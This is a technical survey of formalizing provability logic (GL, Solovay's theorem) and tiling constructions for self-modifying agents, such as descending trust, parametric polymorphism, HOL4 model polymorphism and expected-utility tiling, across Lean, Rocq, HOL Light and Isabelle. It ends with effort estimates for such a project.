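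A formalizer usually starts with an arithmetical sentence ψ from the diagonal lemma and wants to know that T proves ψ ↔ f(D). Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* has the right form of the theorem for this. If ⊡B is short for B ∧ □B, and A(p) contains no other letters, GL proves

⊡(p ↔ A(p)) ↔ ⊡(p ↔ D).

Here p is an ordinary letter, so a realization can send it to ψ. T proves the equation for ψ, and by D1 it also proves that the equation is provable. By arithmetical soundness, T then proves ψ ↔ f(D).

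### Solovay's theorem

Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL is also arithmetically complete, which means that if PA proves f(A) for every realization f, then GL proves A. The proof starts from a formula A that GL doesn't prove and a finite model in which A is false. Solovay constructed arithmetical sentences that simulate the worlds of this model and used them to define a realization f for which PA doesn't prove f(A).

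Solovay's theorem turns small Kripke models into results about what PA cannot prove. For example, if two worlds are accessible from a third, and p is true at one and false at the other, then □p ∨ □¬p is false at the third. By Solovay's theorem, there is a sentence σ for which PA doesn't prove □σ ∨ □¬σ, so PA neither proves nor refutes σ.

Formalizing the obstacle doesn't require Solovay's theorem, because Löb's theorem is enough. Solovay's theorem shows that GL isn't missing a principle. If GL doesn't prove a modal formula, PA fails to prove at least one of its instances, so looking for a general proof in PA is pointless.

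The theorem holds for every T that extends IΣ1, has a suitably simple set of axioms, and proves no false Σ1 sentences. For other theories, the provability logic can be stronger than GL. For example, PA plus the axiom □(0 = 1) is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, so its provability logic is GL plus the axiom □⊥.

Solovay also showed which modal formulas have only true realizations, assuming that all theorems of T are true. They form a logic called S, whose axioms are the theorems of GL and all formulas □A → A, and whose only rule is modus ponens. S is not closed under necessitation. If it were, it would contain □(□⊥ → ⊥), then □⊥ by Löb's axiom, and finally ⊥ by □⊥ → ⊥.

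S describes a parent whose theory is stronger than its child's. Suppose the child reasons in T and the parent in U, which adds □σ → σ to T for every sentence σ, where □ still means provability in T. If all theorems of U are true, S contains exactly the modal principles about T that U proves for all sentences. The parent can rely on □A → A, but necessitation fails because T can't prove all its instances.

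### Where GL is enough

GL is well suited to agents defined by modal formulas. Suppose two programs play a game, and each cooperates exactly when T proves that the other cooperates. Let p mean that one program cooperates and q that the other does. The equations are p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p. At rank 0 both boxes are true, so p and q are true, and the same reasoning applies at every higher rank. GL therefore proves both, and the programs cooperate.

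If the opponent always defects, q is ⊥ and the remaining program satisfies p ↔ □⊥, so p is true at rank 0 and false at every higher rank. If T proves only truths, each □ⁿ⊥ is false in arithmetic. The program's actual behavior is then the value of p at high ranks, which means it defects.

These examples need only GL because each program has two actions and both programs use the same theory T. GL is also enough for the Löbian obstacle if the child has a fixed finite list of actions and uses the same theory as its parent. A theorem that covers lists of every length needs induction outside GL, since each length has its own formula.

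### Quantifiers and several theories

If the child has infinitely many possible actions, the parent needs the quantified statement ∀b (□φ(ḃ) → φ(b)), which GL can't express. Adding quantifiers to GL in the obvious way loses most of what makes GL useful. Franco Montagna showed in 1984 that the resulting logic isn't complete for any class of frames, isn't arithmetically complete for PA, and lacks the fixed-point property. No other computable list of axioms would make it arithmetically complete, because Valery Vardanyan proved in 1986 that no program can list exactly the quantified principles that PA proves for every realization.

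Quantifiers also make mistakes about trust more likely. PA proves □∀x A(x) → ∀x □A(ẋ), but the converse can be false. Let A(x) mean that x doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, it proves A(n) for each particular number n, by checking n. It doesn't prove ∀x A(x), because that would prove its own consistency. A parent that knows its child has a proof for each action therefore can't assume that one proof covers them all.

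Ana de Almeida Borges and Joost Joosten found a decidable, arithmetically complete fragment called QRC1, and de Almeida Borges formalized its soundness and modal completeness in Rocq. Its formulas use only "and", ◇ and ∀. Because they can't contain implications, they can't express Löb's axiom or the parent's trust, so QRC1 doesn't help with tiling.

The other limitation of GL is that its box stands for one theory, whereas some tiling designs give each generation of agents a different theory. Giorgi Japaridze's logic GLB has two boxes, [0] and [1], each with GL's axioms and rules, and two more axioms:

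- [0]A → [1]A
- ⟨0⟩A → [1]⟨0⟩A, where ⟨0⟩A means ¬[0]¬A.

GLB proves [1]([0]A → A), which means that, for each A, the theory of [1] proves that if the theory of [0] proves A, then A. If [0]A is true, then so is [1]A. If [0]A is false, then ⟨0⟩¬A is true, so the second axiom gives [1]¬[0]A. Either [1]A or [1]¬[0]A implies [1]([0]A → A).

However, no agent could use the theory that [1] stands for. In Japaridze's interpretation, [0] means provability in PA, and [1] means provability in PA with an extra axiom ∀x ¬A(x) whenever PA proves ¬A(n) for every number n. No program can recognize all these axioms, so an agent couldn't check proofs that use them. Choosing another theory for [1] doesn't help, because the axiom ⟨0⟩A → [1]⟨0⟩A requires the theory to prove every true statement of the form "PA doesn't refute A", and a consistent theory with checkable proofs can't do that.

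GLP extends GLB to infinitely many boxes. It is decidable, with the same complexity as GL, and arithmetically complete for its intended meaning, but as a model of agents it has the same problem as GLB. Logicians, including Timothy Carlson in 1986, have also studied logics with boxes for two ordinary theories. Someone formalizing a tiling design with several theories could assume only the box properties that the design needs, as the conditional version of Löb's theorem does for one box. GL also can't express limits on proof length, so it doesn't cover the bounded agents.

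### HOL Light: a proof of completeness and a tactic

Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2022), in *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light*, prove that GL is sound and complete for finite transitive irreflexive frames. They follow Boolos's textbook and build worlds from lists of subformulas. The code comes with HOL Light, mainly in four files, one each for general modal logic, GL's axioms, completeness and the decision procedure.

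In principle, completeness lets us decide whether GL proves a formula by checking all models up to a certain size, but this would need far more memory than the problem requires. Maggesi and Perini Brogi therefore search for proofs in a sequent calculus by Sara Negri that labels each formula with a world. If the search succeeds, the tactic produces a HOL Light theorem stating that GL proves the formula. If it fails, the tactic prints the information needed to construct a countermodel.

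Negri proved on paper that the search always terminates, but this proof isn't checked in HOL Light. The missing check doesn't affect the correctness of the theorems, since HOL Light's kernel checks every step. Saitou and Noguchi formalized almost the same calculus in Lean, including termination, but their version doesn't run as a tactic. Someone working in Lean might still use HOL Light to test a modal lemma before trying to prove it.

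A successor library, HOLMS, extends this approach to several modal logics, including Grzegorczyk logic, in which □A means that A is both provable and true. □A → A is then trivially valid, but the obstacle remains because the parent would have to show that A is true as well as provable.

### Rocq: cut elimination and interpolation

Goré, Ramanayake and Shillito formalized cut elimination for GL in Rocq. Cut elimination turns any proof into one without cuts, which are steps that use an intermediate lemma. Logicians had long disputed whether the procedure for GL terminates, and the Rocq proof verifies Jude Brighton's argument that it does. Saitou and Noguchi derive cut elimination from completeness in their Lean development, which gives no procedure for transforming a proof, but the Löbian obstacle doesn't require one.

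Hugo Férée and colleagues formalized uniform interpolation for GL in Rocq, and found and corrected a gap in the published proof they started from. Craig interpolation for GL means that if GL proves A → B, there is a formula C, containing only letters that A and B share, such that GL proves A → C and C → B. Uniform interpolation is stronger because C depends only on A and on which letters C may contain, not on the rest of B.

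Uniform interpolation yields the fixed-point theorem, but only with some more work. On finite models, the equation p ↔ A(p) determines p, so by completeness GL proves

⊡(p ↔ A(p)) ∧ p → (⊡(q ↔ A(q)) → q).

The two sides share only the other letters of A, so an interpolant D contains neither p nor q, and GL proves ⊡(p ↔ A(p)) → (p ↔ D). To show that D solves the equation, we take any finite model and choose new values for p, rank by rank, so that p ↔ A(p) is true everywhere. Then p and D agree everywhere, so D ↔ A(D) is true. Since D doesn't contain p, D ↔ A(D) is also true with the old values of p, and completeness gives a proof in GL. It is unclear whether anyone has carried out these steps in Rocq.

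### Lean: the fixed-point theorem and Solovay's theorem

Saitou and Noguchi machine-checked the fixed-point theorem in Lean 4, using a sequent calculus and Craig interpolation to prove that the solution exists and is unique. Lean can compute the solution from a derivation in the calculus, but the user has to enter that derivation by hand.

Their uniqueness statement covers only modal formulas E for which GL proves E ↔ A(E). A formalizer with an arithmetical sentence from the diagonal lemma still has to prove the version in which p is a propositional letter. That proof should be short because the library already contains a completeness proof. In a finite model where p ↔ A(p) is true at every world, induction on rank shows that p and D have the same truth value at each world.

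Gignoux's thesis has a separate Lean 4 proof of Craig interpolation, using proofs that may contain cycles. It includes the rules for □B(p) and ◇B(p), but not the full fixed-point theorem. These rules are enough for Gödel's and Henkin's sentences and, with the substitution above, for Löb's. According to Reservoir's *Craig Interpolation for GL via Coalgebraic Proofs in Lean 4*, the code has no unproved steps.

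Saitou and Noguchi also formalized both of Solovay's theorems, and they know of no earlier formalization of the arithmetical side of provability logic. On April 6, 2025, seven months after formalizing the incompleteness theorems, they finished formalizing the proof that GL is the provability logic of PA. They later added Lev Beklemishev's classification, which determines the possible sets of modal principles that one theory can prove about provability in another.

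They give no line counts, but they say that most of the classification, together with a reorganization of the code, took about three weeks of work with Claude, Anthropic's AI system. A person chose the strategy and wrote the formal statements, and Claude filled in most of the proofs. Two related results, neither of which is needed for the Löbian obstacle, still have missing proofs. One is that a logic called D, between GL and S, is the provability logic of a certain pair of theories. The other is that a single realization works for all the formulas that GL doesn't prove.

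The paper's version is in a separate repository, ProvabilityLogic, but Reservoir lists arithmetical completeness and the classification as part of Foundation. A formalizer should check which copy is current before importing it.

| Work | System | Method | Main results for GL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maggesi and Perini Brogi | HOL Light | Lists of subformulas, labelled sequents | Completeness, decision tactic |
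| Goré, Ramanayake and Shillito | Rocq | Transformation of proofs | Cut elimination |
| Férée and colleagues | Rocq | Sequent calculus | Uniform interpolation |
| Gignoux | Lean 4 | Proofs with cycles | Craig interpolation, special cases of the fixed-point theorem |
| Saitou and Noguchi | Lean 4 | Sequent calculus, finite models, arithmetic | Completeness, fixed-point theorem, Solovay's theorems, classification |

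### Isabelle and Agda

In Isabelle, Popescu and Traytel's abstract theorems don't treat GL as a logic of its own. In Agda, Rovira formalized some results about frames for interpretability logic, which adds to GL an operator for translations between theories. It is unclear whether Isabelle or Agda has a completeness proof for GL. Formalizing the axioms and arithmetical soundness would be a small job in both, since soundness needs only an induction over GL's few axioms and rules once the conditions on □ are available. A decision procedure or Solovay's theorem would be much more work, so a project that needs either should probably start in HOL Light or Lean.

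## Tiling constructions that avoid the obstacle and what they need

Löb's theorem stops an agent from proving that everything its own theory proves is true. The agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker theory, or trust a successor for one step fewer than the agent itself promises. Both constructions are easy to state in arithmetic, but carrying them out inside a proof assistant requires a model of the assistant's own logic, which in turn requires a strong axiom of set theory. Agents that maximize expected utility avoid Löb's theorem altogether, but their tiling theorem makes strong assumptions about what the agent knows about itself.

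### Descending trust

The simplest construction gives each agent a theory that proves its successor's theory sound. Write □ₙ for provability in Tₙ, and define three theories:

- T₀ is PA.
- T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom □₀φ → φ for every sentence φ.
- T₂ is T₁ plus the axiom □₁φ → φ for every sentence φ.

A family of axioms like □₀φ → φ is called a reflection schema. All theorems of T₀ are true of the natural numbers, so the axioms that T₁ adds are also true. All theorems of T₁ are therefore true, and the same reasoning applies to T₂.

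Suppose the agents A₂, A₁ and A₀ share a goal G, and each acts only on proofs in the theory with the same subscript. Suppose also that A₂ can build A₁ by performing an action a.

1. From A₁'s source code, T₂ proves that if A₂ performs a, then A₁ will perform some action b for which □₁(Do(b) → G).
2. The reflection axioms of T₂ turn □₁(Do(b) → G) into Do(b) → G.
3. So T₂ proves Do(a) → G, and A₂ may build A₁.

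A₁ can approve A₀ in the same way, using T₁ and □₀. But A₀ can't approve another agent that reasons in PA, because PA doesn't prove its own reflection schema. Three levels therefore allow two replacements.

The proof of Löb's theorem fails here at one step. If we carry out the proof in T₁ with □₀ in place of □, it works as far as proving the diagonal sentence ψ. The next step requires □₀ψ, which is true only if T₀ proves ψ, but T₁'s proof of ψ used a reflection axiom that T₀ lacks.

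The agents lose reasoning power with every replacement. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA and floods a building if it finds one. T₁ proves that the program is harmless, since □₀(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is one of its axioms. PA can't prove this, so only A₁ is allowed to install the program, not A₀.

Adding more levels, even infinitely many, still allows only finitely many replacements. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, trace such hierarchies to Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman, who continued them through infinite ordinals. For example, the union of all the Tₙ proves the reflection schema for each Tₙ. An agent that uses this union can give its successor any level n, but then only n further replacements are possible. Starting at a higher ordinal doesn't remove the limit, because every descending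 sequence of ordinals is finite. The agent at the bottom, A₀, could still trust a successor that uses only finitely many of A₀'s axioms, because for any fixed finite part of PA, PA proves that φ is true if that part proves φ. The same holds for ZF.

At least one proof assistant, Nuprl, has used levels like these. Allen and colleagues extended it with a rule that infers φ from "φ is provable". Each use of the rule has a level, and the proof of φ may use the rule only at lower levels.

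A formalizer in Lean could build T₁ and T₂ with Saitou and Noguchi's Foundation library. The main new task is showing that a simple formula recognizes the codes of the reflection axioms. If successors have infinitely many possible actions, the schema must quantify over those actions, as the parent's trust did. The argument for approving A₁ does not use D1, D2 or D3, because the trust is an axiom.

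### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) also describe a way to keep one theory for all generations. The theory has a parameter κ, a constant that stands for an unspecified natural number. A proof works for every value of κ, much as polymorphic code works for every type of input. The version below is a reconstruction, so a formalizer should check it before relying on it.

Let P be PA with the new constant κ and, for every formula φ(x), the axiom

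κ > 0 ∧ □φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1),

where □ means provability in P itself. If P proves something about κ, an agent may conclude it only about κ − 1.

Let Safe(t, v) mean that agent v, and every successor that it permits, behaves safely through the next t replacements. Safe(0, v) concerns only v's own behavior. Safe(t + 1, v) requires Safe(0, v), and also Safe(t, w) for every successor w that v permits. Suppose each agent permits a successor w only if P proves Safe(κ, w). Then P can prove Safe(κ, v₀) for the first agent v₀:

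1. Verify v₀'s own behavior, which gives Safe(0, v₀) and settles the case κ = 0.
2. If κ > 0, let w be any successor that v₀ permits. P proves Safe(κ, w), so the axiom gives Safe(κ − 1, w).
3. This holds for every such w, so Safe(κ, v₀) follows.

The conclusion has the form that v₀ requires of its successors. A successor with the same rule can therefore pass the same test, and so can its own successors, without limit. As in the descending construction, a formal version needs the axiom with an extra variable for w.

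P is also sound for every value of κ. If κ = 0, the new axioms hold trivially. Suppose the natural numbers with κ = n satisfy all axioms of P. If P proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true, so the new axioms also hold for κ = n + 1. By induction, everything P proves about κ is true of every natural number. Therefore, a proof of Safe(κ, v₀) shows that v₀ and its successors stay safe through any number of replacements.

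When φ is 0 = 1, the axiom implies that P is consistent if κ > 0. Löb's theorem still applies to P, so if P proved κ > 0, it would prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent. P doesn't prove κ > 0, because κ can be 0. The hierarchy of theories becomes a hierarchy of assumptions about κ, in which P with κ > 1 proves every κ-free theorem of P with κ > 0.

This construction works only for goals that break down into steps, such as "the plants survive the next t replacements." The goal "someone eventually waters the plants" contains no κ, so the parent can derive success only under the assumption κ > 0 and can't approve a successor that has proved it will succeed. Rewriting the goal as "nothing has gone irreversibly wrong within κ replacements" doesn't help, because an agent that always leaves the watering to its successor meets this condition at every step without ever watering anything,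 provided that delay doesn't irreversibly harm the plants.

This construction needs more syntax than descending trust does. The axioms of P mention provability in P, so stating them requires a self-referential definition, using a tool like the diagonal lemma. The coded language must also include κ. Soundness then follows by ordinary induction in the metatheory.

### Model polymorphism in HOL4

Fallenstein and Kumar carried out a similar construction for higher-order logic in the proof assistant HOL4. They call HOL4's own logic "outer HOL" and the copy formalized inside HOL4 "inner HOL". Their reflection theorems have the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ".

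Fallenstein and Kumar build on a soundness theorem by Kumar and colleagues, which states that everything provable in inner HOL is true in all its models. This alone doesn't show that φ holds in outer HOL, because a model may interpret the symbols of φ in an unintended way. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore wrote a program that takes an outer term, builds a suitable model, and proves that the term's inner copy has the matching value in that model.

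Their example uses a placeholder for safety, with Safe t v defined as v ≠ t + 1. For the sentence "Safe t 0 for all t", the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose inner HOL proves the copy of the sentence.
2. By soundness, the copy is true in the constructed model.
3. By the matching theorem, the copy is true in that model exactly when the original is true.
4. So the original sentence is true.

The program also produces a reflection theorem for false sentences. For example, "Safe t 1 for all t" is false because t = 0 is a counterexample, so the theorem implies that inner HOL doesn't prove it.

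The model needs a type large enough to contain a universe of sets. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that some type μ is a strongly inaccessible cardinal. Such a cardinal is uncountable, and it can't be reached by taking the power set of a smaller set or the union of fewer than μ smaller sets. They prove in HOL4 that a type of this size has a membership relation satisfying the set-theoretic axioms that the soundness theorem assumes. A weaker assumption would be enough for a model of HOL, but set theorists know this one well, which makes the result easier to trust. The program has about 1,800 lines of ML, with about 1,000 lines of supporting proofs.

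So far this is one level of descending trust. Outer HOL assumes an inaccessible cardinal, while the inner proofs may not. If outer HOL assumes n + 1 nested inaccessibles, inner proofs may assume n. Fallenstein and Kumar turn this number into a parameter. Their condition LCA 0 says that the type of individuals, a basic infinite type of HOL, fits inside μ. LCA (t + 1) says that μ is strongly inaccessible and has a smaller subset that satisfies LCA t. The resulting principle is:

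if inner HOL proves ∀t (LCA t → Safe t v), then ∀t (LCA (t + 1) → Safe t v).

They apply the principle to an operating system that may replace itself, including the mechanism for replacing itself, but must never overwrite a certain file. The system installs an update v only with a proof of ∀t (LCA t → Safe t v). To show that the initial system is safe for t + 1 updates, we assume LCA (t + 1). The principle then gives Safe t v for every update v that the system permits, which is what we need. The update uses up the extra cardinal, much as κ fell by one in P. The construction uses a possibly different model for each t, hence the name model polymorphism.

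At the top level, the guarantee for all t requires LCA (t + 1) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that ZFC with a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger assumption, provides this. They describe a Mahlo cardinal as an inaccessible cardinal with as many inaccessibles up to it as it has elements, which is weaker than the standard definition. This weaker property is still enough here, as is any inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many inaccessibles below it.

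According to MIRI, the main difficulties that theory hadn't predicted came from HOL's type variables. The type μ can't contain a copy of itself. If φ mentions μ, the program produces the assumption that μ is smaller than μ, which is never true. Users must also list the definitions that φ depends on, and the program doesn't support added axioms.

Model polymorphism needs a formal semantics for the logic, a soundness proof and a theory of cardinals, all of which HOL4 had before this project began. It doesn't need formulas to be coded as numbers, because inner formulas are syntax trees, and it doesn't use D3.

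### The follow-up and Botworld

MIRI announced that the next goal was to build toy agents inside HOL that reason with model polymorphism. The Future of Life Institute recommended a $36,750 grant for the project, with Kumar, then at Cambridge, as primary investigator.

The planned setting was Botworld, a cellular automaton that Soares and Fallenstein designed and MIRI released. A Botworld robot is part of the world it reasons about, whereas most formal models put the agent outside its environment and connect the two by fixed channels. In *Exploring Botworld*, Soares wrote that the aim was to see how a given agent handles a concrete situation, with complex agents playing simple games. Verifying such an agent is harder than stating the reflection principle. The robots run programs written in a very small language, and an agent that reasons about its world needs Botworld's laws written in that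 language.

The project's latest public output seems to be a set of slides from January 2017 (Kumar, 2017). In them, Kumar calls proofs about AI systems premature in general, because the specifications are still unclear, but presents reasoning about more powerful agents as an area where formal methods could already help. As of October 2026, no Botworld agent with a machine-checked tiling proof seems to have been published. The code for the reflection principle is still available in the *hol-reflection* repository. It builds on CakeML, a separate HOL4 project, so reviving it probably means finding the versions of CakeML and HOL4 that worked with it in 2015.

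### Formalizing a proof assistant's own logic

An agent that reasons in the logic of a proof assistant needs that logic as an object of study. For HOL, Kumar and colleagues did this in several layers:

- data types for the types, terms and theorems of the logic;
- its inference rules, and its rules for adding definitions;
- a meaning for every term in a universe of sets;
- a proof that the rules preserve truth;
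- a proof that a program for the kernel follows the rules.

The program is written in CakeML, a functional programming language. A theorem about an idealized agent doesn't need this last layer, but a guarantee about a running agent does. Much of the work concerns definitions, because they change the logic as a project grows. For each definition rule, the soundness proof must show once that a model of the old theory extends to a model of the new one. After that, anyone who adds a definition only has to meet the rule's preconditions, which may require proving theorems in the old theory.

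In *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach extend the HOL4 formalization, nicknamed Candle, to a logic in which one constant may have different definitions at different types, as in Isabelle. They could reuse most of the syntax but had to use a different model construction. Even a modest change to the definition rules can therefore require a new soundness proof, and a formalizer who wants an agent to reason in Lean's logic can't simply adapt the proof for HOL.

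The theorem prover Milawa avoids the obstacle by replacing its entire proof checker only when given a proof that the old checker's rules also prove every sentence the new checker accepts. In symbols, this is □_new φ → □_old φ. The consequent is □_old φ rather than φ, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The new checker may be faster, but it can't prove anything new. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest an extensible version of HOL that would instead require a proof that the new checker is sound. This would allow stronger checkers too, but they left it for future work.

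### Tiling for agents that maximize expected utility

Demski and colleagues study agents that don't need proofs to act. They ask when such an agent would strictly prefer an action that rewrites its own later behavior. The agent has a finite or infinite set of possible observations, and a policy assigns an action to each one.

Some tiling constructions use updateless decision theory (UDT), which evaluates an action using the beliefs the agent held before its observation. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses the agent $10. Before the flip, however, the policy of paying has an expected value of (100 − 10)/2 = $45, so a UDT agent pays. Many other agents would want to bind themselves in advance to pay, which makes UDT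 a natural candidate for tiling.

For UDT 1.1, which selects a whole policy at once, the tiling theorem is almost immediate. If only outward behavior affects utility, every policy with self-modifications has an equivalent without them, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But the agent doesn't have to trust a later decision, because it makes all its decisions in a single calculation.

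UDT 1.0 selects each action separately, based on what it expects its other choices to be, and this can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a green and a red button, and receives $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red with probability q, pressing red is worth 5q and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q). When q is above 2/3, it presses red, although it would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times.

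The main theorem excludes such cases. It concludes that a UDT 1.0 agent doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action, given five assumptions:

- Limited self-modification: each self-modifying action fixes the agent's response to one other observation, and that response isn't itself a self-modification.
- Fairness: a self-modification is worth as much as an ordinary action that looks the same from outside, given that the agent makes the fixed response anyway.
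- Faith in joint argmax: leaving the later response to the agent's own calculation of the best pair of actions is worth at least as much as the best specific pair.
- Action coordination: the agent is certain that its best later response, considered alone, is also the one in the best pair.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it maximizes expected utility, though it may not know which action results.

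Let m be a self-modification that fixes the later response x, and let m̂ be its ordinary lookalike. By fairness, m is worth the same as the pair (m̂, x), so at most as much as the best pair. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth at most as much as some ordinary first action followed by whatever response the joint calculation yields. By action coordination and knowledge of the procedure, the agent will choose that response anyway. So some ordinary action is worth at least as much as m.

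The agent compares expected utilities, and it doesn't need to predict its later self's choice to know that this later self maximizes expected utility. Nothing in this argument has the form □φ → φ.

The argument depends mostly on faith in joint argmax. Suppose that after waiting, response x is worth 1 and response y is worth 0, and the agent assigns 90% probability to choosing x. Waiting is then worth 0.9, while waiting with x fixed is worth 1, so the agent values the self-modification 0.1 more. In general, the value of a first action is an average over the possible responses, which equals the maximum only if every response with positive probability is a best one. With an ordinary probability distribution, the last three assumptions therefore imply that, after some first action, the agent is certain to respond optimally. Demski and colleagues concede something similar, comparing the assumption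 to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption by allowing a shortfall of ε. The same proof then shows that the agent doesn't prefer any self-modification by more than ε, which is 0.1 in the example. The paper also claims that, under extra conditions, the average shortfall vanishes for certain learning agents, but no one seems to have independently reviewed the proof of this claim.

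A formalization of the theorem needs conditional expectations and maxima over finite sets, but no coding of proofs and no provability predicate. The difficulty is that the agent has beliefs about its own expectations. If a formalizer reads "the action that maximizes my expected utility" as one fixed action, an agent that knows its own procedure is certain that it will take that action, and assigns probability 0 to every other action. Conditional expectations given those other actions are then undefined on paper, but Mathlib evaluates them to 0, so the proof might compile with meaningless values. It seems better to treat the maximizing action as a random variable and to assume that every event the proof conditions on has positive probability.

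That version assumes the agent's self-knowledge without constructing it. Demski and colleagues hope to obtain it from logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them with more computation. However, the early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, which is a problem for a decision theory that relies on the agent's initial beliefs. They only conjecture that further consistency conditions would fix this. Formalizing a stronger theorem that derives self-knowledge from logical induction would also again require much of the arithmetization, since the agent would have to assign probabilities to coded sentences about its own calculations.

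## Choosing a proof assistant, ordering the work and estimating the effort

Lean 4 is the best default for formalizing both results. It has Brouwer's theorem in every dimension and a provability predicate for PA that satisfies D1 to D3. Isabelle seems to be the only other system with a fixed-point theorem and a full provability predicate. In Lean, the core of both results should take one experienced person about 1,000 to 2,300 lines and 3 to 15 weeks. AI provers can now write proofs of this difficulty much faster, so most of the remaining work is choosing and reviewing the definitions.

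### The systems compared

A dash means only that no such work has come up in the earlier sections.

| System | Brouwer's theorem | Provability predicate | GL | Other relevant work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 | On products of simplices, in a separate repository | D1 to D3 for IΣ1, PA and similar theories | Completeness, fixed-point theorem, Solovay's theorems | Kleene's recursion theorem in Mathlib |
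| Isabelle | In the standard library, for types of fixed dimension | D1 to D3 for HF | – | Abstract incompleteness theorems |
| HOL Light | In the library, for types of fixed dimension | D1 to D3 assumed | Completeness, decision tactic | – |
| HOL4 | – | – | – | Soundness of HOL, model polymorphism |
| Rocq | Listed by lean-eval without details | D1 and D2 for PA with lists | Cut elimination, uniform interpolation | Theory of oracle computation |
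| Agda | – | Löb's theorem for a type theory | – | Frames for interpretability logic |

Isabelle needs more work than Lean for both results. Working around its fixed dimensions might add 300 to 1,000 lines to the oracle proof. The Löbian obstacle would be proved for agents that reason in HF rather than PA. Isabelle's advantage is stability, since Brouwer's theorem comes with the system.

The other systems are better for special purposes: HOL4 for agents that reason in higher-order logic, Agda for agents that reason in type theory, and HOL Light for testing modal lemmas.

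### The cost of porting

Nobody seems to have published figures for porting either main ingredient to another system. The history of Brouwer's theorem suggests that the effort varies. HOL Light's proof carried over to Isabelle, which has a similar logic, but even the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4 required a rewrite. When porting, the formalizer doesn't have to find the proof and its lemmas, but still has to do much of the writing.

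Lyu and Li's development has 4,768 lines, including Nash's theorem, so a port of its proof of Brouwer's theorem might take 3,000 to 5,000 lines. Porting the arithmetic in Foundation would take much longer, since Saitou and Noguchi began their main work in 2023 and finished proving both incompleteness theorems in September 2024. The conditional version of Löb's theorem takes 18 lines in Lean, so it's easy to rewrite in any system.

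### Using the Lean libraries together

A Lean project uses one version of Lean and one version of Mathlib, and every library it imports has to work with those versions. Lyu and Li's repository fixes Lean and Mathlib at 4.35.0, and Foundation's `lean-toolchain` file gives the Lean version Foundation needs. Anyone who wants to import both libraries should compare these versions first.

Two libraries may be incompatible even if they use the same Lean version. According to Reservoir's *Lean Eval*, lean-eval's stable configuration and the Stacks library currently both use Lean 4.35.0, but with different revisions of Mathlib. Imports from Stacks therefore fail lean-eval's compatibility check until someone publishes a matching build. Instead of waiting for that build, a formalizer could compile everything from source against one Mathlib revision and repair whatever breaks.

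Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made a bogus proof look checked in Lean 4.33.1. The bug also affects all earlier stable versions and is fixed in 4.34.0-rc1. Lyu and Li's version is recent enough to include the fix. Before using the v1 tag of Foundation, a formalizer should check which Lean version it pins.

None of the work described below needs both libraries in one project. The oracle theorem uses Lyu and Li's repository, and the obstacle uses Foundation. Two separate projects avoid the conflict and can be upgraded independently. If everything must be in one project, it is probably easier to copy in Lyu and Li's five files and adapt them to Foundation's versions, since Foundation is much harder to change.

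### Licences and upkeep

Foundation uses the Apache License 2.0, so other projects may copy and modify its code if they keep the required notices. A formalizer should also check the licence of Lyu and Li's files before copying them.

Solutions to lean-eval problems are less certain to be available. Submitters who choose scheduled release have their code published under the Apache licence two months after acceptance, but others may keep theirs private. A solution may import other libraries, including Stacks, so copying it can add dependencies. lean-eval states that it doesn't test whether code is readable or reusable.

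According to Reservoir, Foundation has two main developers and asks for donations. Saitou and Noguchi also had Japanese research grants. Because so few people maintain Foundation, a project that depends on it should record the exact revision it uses and keep its own copy. The project can reduce its maintenance by offering general lemmas to the libraries. The cube version of Brouwer's theorem belongs in Mathlib, and the rule that turns a proof of ∀x φ(x) into a proof of each instance belongs in Foundation.

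### The order of work

One person should probably do the work in this order:

1. **The conditional obstacle.** It needs no library and forces an early decision about actions, goals and the agent's criterion. Mistakes in these definitions are cheap to fix at this stage.
2. **The obstacle for PA.** Foundation supplies D1 to D3 and the diagonal lemma, so this step mainly tests whether a real theory meets the hypotheses of the conditional theorem.
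3. **The oracle theorem from Brouwer's theorem.** It has no published machine-checked proof, and all the game-theoretic results depend on it.
4. **Applications and limit computability.** The results about Nash equilibria can start with machines given as states. Actual programs and the search for a limit-computable oracle require a coded programming language, so they should come later.
5. **Positive tiling results.** Their definitions are the least settled, and some need tools that Foundation doesn't have yet.

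Two people could start on the conditional obstacle and the oracle theorem at the same time. The theorem about agents that maximize expected utility could also come earlier, because it needs neither library.

Saitou and Noguchi list reflection principles and partial truth definitions among the tools they plan to add to Foundation. Descending trust uses reflection principles as axioms, so the formalizer would have to define them. Partial truth definitions, which are formulas that define truth for sentences of limited complexity, are the standard way to show that PA proves the soundness of each of its finite parts. That result would let the last agent in a descending chain trust a weaker successor.

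### Estimating the work by hand

The estimates below are new and rest on little data. Each is a range, based on a comparable development and adjusted for the differences.

The time estimates assume a rate of 30 to 60 lines a day, or 150 to 300 a week, including false starts. For comparison, Bailitis wrote about 2,450 lines of Coq for a bachelor's thesis, which is about 20 to 30 lines per working day if it took four to six months. Someone who already knows the system should be faster. Each estimate ranges from the time for the fewest lines at the fastest rate to the time for the most lines at the slowest rate.

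The oracle theorem shows how the method works. The closest development, by Lyu and Li, has 4,768 lines. The oracle proof can import its main theorem, so it should be far shorter, but it still has its own limit argument and new definitions. Splitting it into parts gives:

| Part of the oracle proof | Lines |
|---|---|
| States, steps and the probabilities of finite runs | 80–150 |
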